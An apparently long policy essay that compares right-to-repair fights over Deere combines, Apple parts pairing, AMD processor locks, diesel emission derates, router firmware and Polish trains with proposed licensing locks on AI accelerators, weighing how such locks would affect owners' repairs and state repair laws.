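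The payments are small. About $79 million would remain after legal fees, or $395 each for 200,000 farmers. One court document estimates that the class would recover between 26% and 53% of what dealers overcharged, a much larger share than is usual in such cases. If that refers to the full $99 million, the total overcharge was between about $190 million and $380 million, or at most about $1,900 per farmer over eight years. This seems low for such a bitter dispute, perhaps partly because an overcharge is only the extra money on the dealer's bill. Neither the overcharge nor a payment based on labour hours accounts for crops a farmer lost while the combine was waiting for repair.

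Johnston gave the class settlement preliminary approval on May 18, 2026, but it was still awaiting final approval in early December. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Missouri farmer, Jared Wilson, had by then asked the court to suspend the deadlines. Wilson had examined records from 13 farming operations and alleged that some invoices were missing or duplicated and that some repairs were listed under farmers who had already sold the machine. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for December 4. Unless it changes the date, farmers must submit their claims by December 31, and many of them depend on repair data that Deere supplied to do so.

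### The combines stolen from Ukraine

Remote control over farm machines can also be useful to their owners. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm equipment, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and people in Ukraine tracked them by GPS. When the thieves tried to use the combines, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and could still make some money by selling the machines for parts.

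This is probably the best case for a lock in farming. Tracking showed where the combines were, but nobody was going to retrieve them from Chechnya. The lock at least kept the thieves from harvesting with them. Supporters of governance locks could make the same argument about smuggled accelerators, because knowing that a chip is in the wrong country doesn't stop anyone from training a model on it there.

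In Melitopol, though, the lock helped the dealership against people who had robbed it. A smuggler may have paid full price for a chip, and a governance lock would also restrict owners who have broken no rules. The farmers suing Deere objected to needing the dealer's software to repair their own machines, not to theft protection.

### Repairing a locked AI server

Suppose the university from the earlier example has finally obtained licences for its second-hand server, and one of the eight accelerators fails. In Petrie's firmware design, each licence works on only one chip, so the university has to ask the licensing authority for a new licence for the replacement. A technician will probably switch the server off to fit the new part. In the basic version of the design, switching it off wipes the allowances of the seven healthy accelerators, so they need new licences too.

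Other repairs would depend on outsiders to different degrees:

| Repair | What the owner would need | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a fan or power supply while the server runs | No new permission | Nobody |
| Replacing an ordinary memory module with the server off | New licences for all eight accelerators, if they lose their allowance with the power | The licensing authority |
| Reinstalling damaged accelerator firmware | A file signed by the maker, and possibly a new licence after the restart | The maker or the authority |
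| Replacing one accelerator | A licence for the new chip, and possibly seven more for the others | The authority, or the maker if it has to confirm the new chip's identity |
| Opening a sealed enclosure around an accelerator | New secret keys, if opening it wiped the old ones | The maker |

Owners of today's accelerators already depend on the maker for signed firmware and usually for spare parts. A lock would add to this dependence, and the memory module repair is the clearest example. The server wouldn't be able to do its main job until the authority replied, even though the fault was fixed and nobody had touched an accelerator.

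The authority might have good reason to refuse or delay a licence for a replacement accelerator, since a smuggler could falsely report a broken chip to get a licence for an extra one. A careful authority would want evidence, such as the failed chip's serial number and proof that it was scrapped or returned. A technician who bought the replacement from a broker may not have these documents.

The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Assume that an hour of work on one accelerator is worth $2.50 and that the whole server is idle for five days:

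8 accelerators × 24 hours × 5 days × $2.50 = $2,400.

Without a lock, the seven working accelerators could usually have kept running until the replacement was ready. The university would then have lost only $300, the value of one chip's use for five days, so the lock would account for the other $2,100. If a paperwork dispute kept the whole server idle for 30 days, the loss would be $14,400.

These figures apply only if the server would have been busy all the time, which is rare in a university department. They also leave out a missed conference deadline or the salary of a researcher with nothing to run. Still, the university can limit its loss by renting accelerators from a cloud company for a week, while a farmer whose combine fails at harvest often can't borrow one because the neighbours are all using theirs. Renting cloud accelerators is harder for a hospital whose patient data may not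 leave the building.

### How far the comparison goes

The farmers' complaint about dependence applies almost unchanged to a locked server. Both owners have the machine, the part and the skill, but need someone else's software or licence to make the machine run. A licensing authority could be much faster than Deere's dealers, because software can issue a licence in seconds while a technician has to drive to the farm. But if the authority refuses, the server's owner has fewer alternatives. Some farmers hacked their tractors' software to get them running again, and the designers of a governance lock would try hard to make such hacking impossible.

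The monopoly complaint applies only in some circumstances, and it mostly fails against a licensing authority, which has no repair business to protect. If the agency were slow or overcautious, the owner's complaint would be about bad administration, and the remedies would be deadlines and a right of appeal.

The chip maker could still gain the repair trade if the authority issued replacement licences only for work by maker-approved technicians, because the authority trusted them to report honestly. The maker could then decide who could compete for repairs, and it would profit from the parts, which is very close to what the FTC alleged against Deere. It would also have a better defence than Deere had, because it could say it was only following the authority's rules.

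Johnston's reasoning about lifetime costs also suggests that buyers of used servers would have the strongest case, because they are least able to study a lock before buying and most likely to need repairs soon.

The FTC's remedy is the part of the Deere case that is hardest to apply to chips. One of the 27 functions that Deere must share is disabling "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair requires it. That is sensible for a tractor, where such a lock mostly protects the owner. The order also lets Deere check a user's credentials and require the owner's consent before an independent repairer uses the tools. Neither safeguard would help with a governance lock, because that lock restricts the owner. If Congress copied this wording into a repair law for accelerators, any owner could remove the lock by claiming that a repair required it.

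The FTC order's section on access to repair tools does not require Deere to go against any law, regulation or official "guidance". The same exception in a repair rule for chips would probably let a maker withhold any tool that removed a lock required by law. However, the exception is broad, and a maker that wanted to protect its repair business might also use it to withhold harmless tools.

Most repair tools work without altering the lock. A technician can read fault codes, test memory and reinstall signed firmware without the authority's private key, and none of these jobs adds cycles to a chip's allowance. Tools that can reset the meter, erase the record of used licences or load unsigned firmware are dangerous, but a factory may well want some of them for refurbishing returned chips. Deere's dealers did everything with one program. If a chip maker did the same, it could not share its diagnostics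 without also sharing the tools to remove the lock.

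## Parts tied to one machine: Apple devices and accelerator boards

A working spare part for a phone or game console, like a new controller in a Deere combine, may be useless until the machine's software recognises it. Manufacturers used to be proud that their parts were interchangeable. In 1908 Henry Leland, the founder of Cadillac, staged a demonstration in which mechanics took three cars apart, mixed up the pieces, rebuilt the cars and drove them about 500 miles. Perzanowski contrasts this with Microsoft and Sony, which pair a game console's disc drive with its main circuit board, so an owner can't replace a broken drive with an identical one from another console.

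A governance lock would have a similar effect on accelerators, because it requires each chip to have an identity that the owner cannot change or move.

### How pairing works

In parts pairing, the manufacturer records the serial number of a component, such as a screen or camera, in the phone at the factory. The component stores the same number in a small memory chip, and the phone's software later checks that the two match. If an independent repairer fits a screen from another phone, the numbers differ, even if the two screens are otherwise identical.

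The maker decides whether the software then shows a warning, switches off one feature or disables the component altogether. For example, iPhones with an unapproved screen have lost True Tone, which adjusts the display's colours to the light in the room. Restoring it meant running Apple's software, which checked the new screen with Apple and updated the phone's record.

Part of this process is ordinary engineering. No two screens or cameras are exactly alike, so the factory measures each one and stores corrections for it. A replacement needs its own corrections to work properly, so a maker that controls the calibration software also controls who can finish the repair.

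### Apple's reasons and the repairers' reply

Apple (2024) describes pairing as confirming whether a part is genuine and gathering information about it, and calls this critical to privacy, security and safety. The security argument is most convincing for the sensors that recognise a face or fingerprint. If a phone trusted any sensor, somebody could fit a doctored one that reported a match for every finger. The safety argument applies best to batteries, since a badly made one can catch fire. Pairing also makes theft less profitable, because without it a thief who can't unlock a stolen phone could still sell its parts.

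These reasons don't justify everything Apple has done with pairing. Perzanowski describes how, in 2016, a software update disabled thousands of iPhones that independent shops had repaired and that had worked normally for weeks or months. The update detected a replacement connector between the home button and the fingerprint sensor and stopped the whole phone from starting, locking owners out of their contacts and photos. A suspicious fingerprint sensor is a good reason to turn off fingerprint unlocking and require a passcode, but not to disable the phone. Apple eventually restored the phones after a public backlash and a class-action lawsuit.

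A check for counterfeits also doesn't explain why a genuine screen from one iPhone shouldn't work fully in another. In April 2024 Apple announced that it would largely drop this restriction, starting with some iPhone models that autumn. The phone would calibrate a used Apple part itself after a repairer installed it, and future iPhones would support used face and fingerprint sensors. Repairers would no longer have to give a phone's serial number when they ordered most parts. Apple would also extend Activation Lock, its anti-theft feature, to parts, so that a phone would restrict calibration of any part taken from a device whose owner had locked it or marked it as lost.

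The announcement covered only genuine Apple parts, so it offered little to a repairer with a cheaper screen from another manufacturer. Used genuine parts had needed Apple's approval each time, but would now work by default unless they came from a locked or lost phone.

### The state laws

Apple's announcement came about two weeks after Oregon's governor signed the first US ban on parts pairing. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1596* (2024) forbids makers from using pairing to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement part, even one the maker hasn't approved. Makers also may not use pairing to reduce a device's performance or to display misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner can't immediately dismiss. They can still restrict a battery that has overheated. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000 a day.

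Washington and Colorado have since passed similar bans. Both states still let makers pair biometric sensors that aren't built into a commonly replaced part, such as a screen or battery. Colorado also lets makers use pairing to record and display a device's repair history. Minnesota bars makers from supplying parts on terms that require the maker or an authorised repairer to approve a part before it works.

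These laws differ most in which products they cover:

| State | Products covered by the pairing rule | Data-centre servers |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Household electronics first made and sold after January 1, 2025 | Not covered |
| Washington | Household electronics first made and sold after January 1, 2026 | Not covered |
| Colorado | Most electronics first made and sold after January 1, 2026 | Apparently covered |
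| Minnesota | Most electronics sold since July 1, 2021 | Not covered if intended for critical infrastructure |

Oregon and Washington also exclude any product that has never been offered for retail sale, which would rule out most AI servers even if a few people kept one at home. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1483* (2025) lists this exemption with many others, including solar equipment and fire alarms.

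Other states have written repair laws without banning pairing. The law firm survey *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) counts 13 states with some kind of repair law by July 2026, six of them added since September 2024. Nine of the 13 have laws on electronics. Texas explicitly allows pairing, which Oregon tried to stop. Its law took effect on September 1, 2026, and lets makers require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part works, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). A Texan could therefore get a spare accelerator under the state's repair law and still need the maker's permission to use it.

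### Colorado and business equipment

Of these pairing bans, only Colorado's is likely to matter to the owner of an AI server. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) covers any hardware product that depends on digital electronics to work, and has no household-use requirement. It excludes cars, medical devices, game consoles, industrial equipment and much else, but not servers or data centres. A maker might argue that a server counts as industrial equipment, but if that were clearly right, the bill that divided the state's legislature in 2026 would have been unnecessary.

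That bill would have exempted information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure. It used the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails* reports two sponsors' arguments for the bill. Anthony Hartsook, who had worked on critical infrastructure at the Pentagon, said attackers could use repair instructions to reverse-engineer vital systems. Marc Snyder said every other state with a comparable law had such an exemption. Minnesota's law has one. Oregon's doesn't mention critical infrastructure, but it covers only household products, which has much the same effect for servers.

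Jake Blough, a retired computer repairer, replied that power plants and shops buy the same routers and servers. An elementary school could lose the right to repair its own server because a power plant used the same model for its accounts. Consumer Reports (2026) also called the definition too broad. Its letter listed data centres among the buyers of such equipment. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation’s Strongest Right to Repair Law* argued that the exemption would help the network-equipment maker Cisco keep its monopoly on servicing its products.

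Blough's objection is hard to answer, because the maker of a general-purpose server often can't know where it will end up. The sponsors tried to solve this by letting the attorney general review exemptions. The attorney general would have considered how buyers were meant to use the equipment, and whether the maker sold it through business or government contracts rather than in shops. AI servers would have been among the easiest products to exempt on those grounds. The university's second-hand server might have lost its coverage because of the contract its first owner signed.

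The Colorado Senate passed the bill 22 to 13 on April 16, 2026, but a House committee killed it 7 to 4 eleven days later (Colorado General Assembly, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair*, 2026). Colorado's law therefore still appears to cover AI servers, though no court has confirmed this. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) had found no enforcement of any state's law by late August. The first cases in Colorado may help settle what the law covers. Bode (2026), in *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law*, reports that Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, has sued three manufacturers for withholding parts and tools. The manufacturers make restaurant payment terminals, meeting-room cameras and digital film equipment, and sell largely to businesses.

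Colorado defines parts pairing as using software to identify components "through a unique identifier". Offline licensing fits that definition well, since each licence works only on the chip whose number it contains. If a maker added such a lock voluntarily, perhaps in return for easier export approvals, a Colorado owner who installed a working replacement chip couldn't use it until the authority approved it. The owner could argue that the maker had broken the ban on parts pairing. The maker would probably reply that the authority was withholding the approval, but that seems a weak defence, since the maker chose to build the check into the chip.

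The owner would have a much weaker case against a lock that Congress required, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Colorado's act also doesn't authorise owners to alter equipment in ways that break federal or state rules. It requires makers of tractors and powered wheelchairs to help owners reset security locks that a repair has disabled, but the legislature chose not to extend that duty to other electronics. Older chips have even less protection. The pairing ban would probably not apply to a lock added by a firmware update to Nvidia's H100, because the chip launched in 2022.

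### AMD's Platform Secure Boot

Data centres already have a milder form of pairing. In 2018 the server review site ServeTheHome found that an AMD EPYC processor it had tested in a Dell server no longer worked in machines from other makers. The cause was an AMD feature called Platform Secure Boot, which the site explained in 2020 in *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*.

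AMD shipped its processors unlocked. When a new processor first started up in a Dell server with the locking feature enabled, the server blew one-time fuses inside the processor that tied it to the key Dell used to sign its firmware. From then on, the processor would run only on boards that used the same key. This protected the owner from an attacker who planted hostile code in the firmware, and ServeTheHome reports that large customers were asking for this. The site's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo did the same in its EPYC servers and in a workstation. ServeTheHome began investigating Lenovo after a buyer found the lock on several machines.

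Platform Secure Boot ties a processor to a brand of board rather than to one machine, so an owner can still move it between two Dell servers. But it is harsher than Apple's pairing in one way, because nobody can restore a blown fuse. Dell admitted the trade-off to ServeTheHome but said few customers retiring old equipment wanted to reuse the processors in other makers' servers. The next owner may well want to, but can't tell from the outside of a processor whether its fuses have blown.

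The server maker HPE avoided the problem by storing its key in a management chip on the circuit board, which left the processor free to work in other servers. ServeTheHome first reported, after asking HPE, that the company used AMD's feature, but HPE then corrected this.

HPE's method works because the owner wants the protection and has no reason to move the processor to a board without it. An owner who disliked the rule enforced by a governance lock would move the processor, so that lock has to be in the accelerator itself or in something the owner cannot separate from it.

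### Replacing and salvaging modules

In a typical eight-accelerator server, each accelerator sits on its own small circuit board, called a module, with its fastest memory in the same package and its power circuits around it. The eight modules plug into a large baseboard, where switch chips pass data between them. A metal heat sink cools each module. The server also has ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies.

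Suppose a technician replaces one of the university's modules with a used one of the same model. With Petrie's single-chip licences, the authority has only one new number to approve. A badly designed lock might instead require one licence for the whole server, listing all eight chips and the baseboard. Changing any of them would then invalidate the whole server's licence, even if licences could otherwise survive a restart. The authority would gain very little from this, because it can already learn which chips are running from eight separate licences.

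The repair would be easier for the university if the technician could copy the dead chip's identity onto its replacement. The authority would see the same eight numbers as before, and nobody would have to apply for anything. But then a smuggler could buy dead modules as scrap and copy their identities onto smuggled chips, which the authority would mistake for the approved originals. If someone could copy an identity many times, a single licence might cover a thousand chips. To prevent this, the maker has to give each chip a secret key that nobody can read out, which the chip uses to prove that its number is its own.

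To speed up approval, the authority could borrow from Apple's treatment of used parts and automatically license any replacement chip that nobody had reported missing. This would work well against thieves, because their victims have a reason to report the loss, but badly against a smuggler who bought the chips legally and shipped them abroad, because nobody else would know they were missing. The authority would therefore need somewhat stricter rules than Apple's.

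Suppose the university has two broken servers. Server A has eight good modules but a burnt baseboard. Server B has a good baseboard, but three of its eight modules are dead. A technician can move three modules from A to B to get a complete server, with five modules left as spares.

If the lock identifies only the chips, the repair adds no accelerators unknown to the authority. The three modules keep their numbers, and at most the university has to report that they are now in a different server. If the maker has also paired every module with its original baseboard, none of A's modules will work in B. Server B is left with five accelerators, and A's eight good modules are useless until the maker approves the move, which it may never do if it has stopped supporting the model.

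The same thing can happen with individual modules. One might have a good chip and a burnt power component, while another has a dead chip and good power components. A skilled technician can move a good power component to the module with the working chip, and that chip keeps its identity. A lock would prevent this repair only if it also checked the small circuit board.

### Which parts need an identity

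A sensible test is whether replacing a part could let someone do computing that the rule forbids. The accelerator chip clearly needs an identity by this test. Fans, power supplies, heat sinks and the server's ordinary memory don't, because smugglers can buy them anywhere and none of them can train a model. The accelerator's own fast memory is in the same package as the chip, so ordinary repairers don't replace it separately and pairing it would achieve nothing.

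Makers may have other reasons to check some of these parts, since a poor heat sink can ruin an expensive chip and faulty memory can corrupt weeks of work. But a temperature sensor detects bad cooling whoever made the heat sink, and a memory test finds errors that checking a serial number would miss. At most, these risks justify a warning that the owner can dismiss, which Colorado's law already allows if the warning isn't misleading.

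The baseboard is a harder case. It doesn't matter to a rule that only meters each chip's work. But if a rule limits how many accelerators can work together, the baseboard's switch chips may matter a great deal, because someone could replace them with altered ones that hide the cluster's true size. The lock would then need to check that the switches are approved. It could accept any approved switch, much as Platform Secure Boot accepts any of a vendor's boards, so the owner could still use a baseboard from another server.

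The maker would have to bind a lock in a separate chip, such as the guarantee processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose, to its accelerator. Otherwise, an owner could defeat the lock by swapping in a chip that approved every request. But if the guarantee processor failed, the owner couldn't use a working accelerator until the maker paired it with a replacement. Putting the lock inside the accelerator avoids that particular repair.

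A law requiring governance locks could limit pairing to the accelerator and any other chip that enforces the rule. Without that limit, a maker could also pair the memory and cooling parts and tell customers that the government required it.

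## Locks required for a public purpose: engines, radios, phones and computers

Deere and Apple chose to lock their own products, and repair campaigners could ask what the companies gained. Supporters of governance locks have a good argument that their case is different. A farmer who botches a repair bears most of the damage, but governance locks are meant to protect people who never bought a chip, for example from a cyberattack planned with a powerful AI system. Property law has never given owners a right to endanger strangers, so on this view the farmers' arguments don't apply.

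The reply addresses the charge of greed, but a lock can still be bad even if its purpose is good. Public rules have already led to locks on engines, radios and phones, and owners have fared much better under some of these locks than others.

### Power cuts in diesel engines

The existing lock closest to a governance lock is in the engines of diesel trucks and tractors. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Since 2010 nearly all new diesel trucks in the United States have cleaned their exhaust with diesel exhaust fluid, or DEF, a mixture of urea and water. The truck sprays the fluid into the hot exhaust, where the urea turns into ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with the NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

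A diesel engine would run well without diesel exhaust fluid (DEF), and refilling the tank costs money, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to give owners a reason to do it. Sensors measure how much fluid is in the tank and whether it is strong enough. If something is wrong, the engine's computer shows a warning and later cuts the engine's power or the vehicle's top speed. The top speed could be as low as five miles an hour, according to EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid*.

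For truck engines from model year 2027, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) lists the faults that trigger a speed limit, including weak fluid, a missing catalyst and a disconnected pump or sensor. The limit gets lower as driving hours add up, and switching the engine off doesn't reset that count.

The engine's computer can't tell whether the owner unplugged a sensor or the sensor broke. EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Sensor Guidance Letter* (2026) acknowledges that a failed sensor can cut an engine's power even when there is enough fluid and nothing is wrong with the emissions. In 2021 a sensor error caused failures in every brand and led to an industry-wide recall. Farm machines used to have only four hours after a fault before the engine dropped to idle, which might not be long enough for a mechanic to arrive during harvest.

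The parts of a governance lock could also break. If a fault in its secure memory corrupted the record of used licences, the chip might reject a valid licence, and the authority could not easily tell whether the chip's owner was cheating.

In August 2025 the EPA offered makers slower schedules, which they could adopt if they wished. EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Nonroad Compression-Ignition* (2025) gives these limits, counted from the moment the engine confirms a fault:

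| Machine | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours | 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
| Motor coach | 10% less torque after 3,000 miles or 40 hours | 50 mph after 10,500 miles or 200 hours |
| Tractor or other off-road machine | 25% less torque after 36 hours | After 100 hours, either 50% less torque, or idling only or no restart |

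A truck that has lost 15% of its torque, the engine's turning force, climbs hills slowly but can still reach a workshop. Petrie's firmware lock would instead stop an accelerator all at once.

The new schedules didn't automatically reach trucks that people already owned. The EPA has no legal power to order changes to vehicles in use, so owners had to wait for makers to write new software. Transport Topics' *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception* reports that in July 2026, eleven months after the guidance, Cummins announced updates for more than 1.5 million engines. If a government relaxed its rule on locked accelerators, owners could face the same delay unless the government also required the maker to release an update.

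### Overrides for repair

The Clean Air Act makes it illegal for anyone to knowingly disable a vehicle's emissions controls after its sale, or to sell parts whose main effect is to bypass them. But an owner may disable a control to repair it, or temporarily when that is necessary to repair something else, as long as the control works properly afterwards.

Some manufacturers took the ban to mean that they couldn't help outsiders with any repair that involved temporarily switching off the power cuts. EPA's *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026), a January letter to makers of off-road engines, rejected that reading. Under the letter, repairers may use tools that take an engine out of its approved configuration, provided it returns to that configuration before going back to work. The override should end automatically after the repair,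 and if the fault is still there, the engine should go back to reduced power.

In July, EPA (2026) applied the same exception to road vehicles. It also reminded makers to give owners and independent shops the service information that the makers' own service centres get, though not the makers' software code. The FTC's order against Deere is consistent with this because it covers restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown.

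The August 2025 guidance also allows the operator of an off-road machine to restore full power without a repair for 30 minutes, up to three times per incident. That is long enough to move a tractor out of danger but not to finish a large field. If the same fault returns within 36 hours of being cleared, the engine resumes its schedule where it left off, so an owner can't restart the schedule by clearing the code every morning.

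A similar override would suit a locked accelerator rather well. Suppose each chip could run without a licence for three 30-minute periods after a fault, so that a technician could test the university's repaired server before the authority replied. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the eight chips would perform:

8 × 5,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about one six-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under the 2023 executive order. Even 100,000 smuggled chips would reach only about 0.2% of that threshold. The override would become dangerous only if someone could trigger it repeatedly, so the chip would need a count of incidents that its owner couldn't reset.

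Regulators have reason to worry about what owners do with repair tools. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has criticised right-to-repair laws, cites a 2019 survey in which a third of 770 equipment dealers reported servicing illegally modified machines. Nearly half of the modifications weakened or disabled emissions controls. The survey came from the dealers' own trade association, and the one-third figure counts dealers rather than machines, so it doesn't show how common tampering is. Cato also cites stronger evidence, an EPA estimate that tampering with trucks has released more than 500,000 tons of extra NOx since 2009.

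The federal government has recently backed away from both requiring the lock and punishing people who remove it. In January 2026 the Justice Department decided to stop bringing criminal cases over tampering with emissions software. CBS News reports that the department relied on an untested theory that such violations are only civil offences. Owners can still face civil penalties, and National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) warns that breaking the law remains costly.

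In July the EPA proposed replacing the power cuts on new engines with visible warnings and 90-second alarms. NOx limits would stay the same, according to DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026). The law firm Van Ness Feldman says the power cuts could continue through model year 2028. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

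Environmental groups oppose the proposal, which would turn a fail-closed lock into a fail-open one while keeping the rule it enforces. Emissions from an engine running without the fluid can rise by as much as 100 times. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which several groups signed, estimates that if 2% of heavy road vehicles went without the fluid, total NOx emissions from all heavy road vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by up to 38%. The groups estimate that this would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 early deaths. Nobody yet knows how many drivers would ignore the alarms.

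Still, the estimate helps explain why regulators wanted a lock on every engine. Each truck pollutes by itself, and a few owners who cheat can undo much of what everyone else achieves. Accelerators are different, at least for training, because building a frontier model takes thousands of them working together. A small number may be enough to run a dangerous model someone else trained, but a lock that only meters computing would do little to prevent that because it can't distinguish dangerous jobs from harmless ones.

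### Wi-Fi routers and replacement firmware

A Wi-Fi router that transmits too strongly or on the wrong channel can interfere with other people's equipment, including weather radars near airports. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, adopted rules requiring makers of devices that use the 5 GHz band to secure the software against modification, so that the devices would keep operating as the FCC had authorised.

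Many owners replace their router's firmware with a free alternative such as DD-WRT, often because the maker has stopped fixing security holes. In March 2015 guidance on the new rules, FCC staff asked makers how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". The prpl Foundation (2015) reproduced the passage that September.

FCC officials said they had no intention of banning such firmware. In a statement in Benton Institute's *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology*, they said makers could choose how to prevent interference. But the digital-rights group CDT (2015) pointed out that the agency had also acknowledged that blocking all modification would be an expedient way to comply. That November the FCC clarified that it was not seeking a ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) traces the confusion to an earlier draft that mentioned DD-WRT.

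TP-Link, a large router maker, locked out all third-party firmware anyway. This was probably cheaper than separating the radio settings from the rest of the software. It was also safer for the company, because the FCC could penalise a lock that was too weak, while the rules set no penalty for one that was too strong. Linksys instead stored the radio limits on its WRT routers apart from the main firmware, so owners could replace the firmware without changing the limits.

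A separate violation gave the FCC a chance to correct the problem. Some TP-Link routers let users select another country in the settings, which raised the transmission power above the US limit. In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. The violation involved the 2.4 GHz band, while the software rules covered 5 GHz, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016). SpeedGuide reported that Travis LeBlanc, the FCC's enforcement chief, said makers had to protect the radio settings but users were "otherwise free to customize their routers".

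It is less clear what the settlement required of TP-Link. EFF welcomed it as requiring the company to allow third-party firmware. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) describes a weaker duty to cooperate and share information, which TP-Link could meet even if developers failed to produce working firmware. The settlement also bound only one company.

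Engine makers went too far in much the same way when they cited the Clean Air Act to justify withholding repair tools. In both industries, makers risked more by locking too little than by locking too much. A governance lock would create the same incentive, probably with larger penalties. If the US government told Nvidia to stop owners from tampering with a licence meter, the cheapest response might be to block every driver and diagnostic tool that Nvidia hadn't signed, including harmless open-source ones.

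Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying what makers must leave open as well as what they must lock. Owners would also need somewhere to complain about an excessive lock, since the FCC's correction of TP-Link depended on the company having broken a different rule.

### Phones that the owner can unlock

In 2014, when street robberies for phones were common, Minnesota and California passed laws requiring anti-theft locks on smartphones. Minnesota required makers to include anti-theft software on new phones from July 2015, or to let owners download it free. California's stricter law required phones to prompt their owners to turn on the lock during setup, and required the lock to survive a factory reset. Once activated, the lock prevents an unauthorised user from using the phone's main functions.

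California's law lets owners turn this lock off whenever they like and restore a phone that they get back. It also requires police who want to use the lock to silence someone's phone to follow an existing state law on interrupting communications, which generally calls for a court order.

The locks probably reduced theft. Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. Officials later reported that iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the following year. Because this decline came before the state laws took effect, it is evidence that the lock worked but doesn't show that a mandate was necessary.

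A government can therefore require a lock without taking control away from the owner. This worked for phones because owners and legislators both wanted stolen phones to be useless. Data centres might welcome a similar lock on accelerators, which are small, valuable and easy to resell. But it wouldn't stop an owner from deliberately selling chips to a smuggler, because the owner would hand over the key with the chips. A lock meant to restrain the owner needs someone else to hold the key, and the phone laws are no guide to who that should be.

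### The trains that wouldn't start

A dispute in Poland involves an alleged lock that the owners didn't know about. In 2022, several trains built by the Polish company Newag wouldn't start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. Its mechanics couldn't find the fault, so SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' controllers and analysed it.

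In December 2023 the researchers reported code that disabled a train under certain conditions, such as when it had stood idle for too long. They said one version contained the GPS coordinates of rival workshops and would immobilise a train that spent at least ten days at one of them. They also described an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released the lock.

Newag denies putting any such lock in its trains. It has called the allegations slander that benefits a competitor, suggested that hackers interfered with the software, and warned that altered trains could be unsafe. The researchers say they never modified the software. Newag sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and a Warsaw court held the first hearing in the case in August 2024. By the end of that year, no court had ruled on whether the locks existed or who was responsible for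 them.

If the researchers are right, the lock had no public purpose, but it worked much like one option for accelerators, in which a chip stops if it can't prove that it is in a permitted place. A maker that controlled the list of permitted places could leave out a competitor's repair shop. The owner would see only an error message and might not be able to tell whether an export rule or a sales tactic had caused it.

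SPS learned what it did because outsiders could extract and read the controllers' software. The designers of a governance lock would want to make that difficult, since a smuggler could use the same knowledge to look for weaknesses. They could instead have an independent inspector check every condition that can stop a chip, or they could publish the design, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want to do with their guarantee processor.

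### Montana's right to compute

In April 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the law's central section, published in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

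Most of this resembles strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and which governments often fail. Courts usually apply a much easier test to ordinary economic regulation, asking only whether the legislature had a rational basis for acting. Montana has in effect moved restrictions on computers from the easier test towards the stricter one.

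The law closely follows a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for mostly conservative state lawmakers. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The bill's examples include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Its definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning, so an AI accelerator qualifies.

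The Montana section protects use for "lawful purposes", so a state that banned unlicensed chips might argue that running one was no longer lawful. A court would probably reject that argument, because the same reasoning would justify any restriction. The word "privately" might also exclude the university with the second-hand server if it were a state university.

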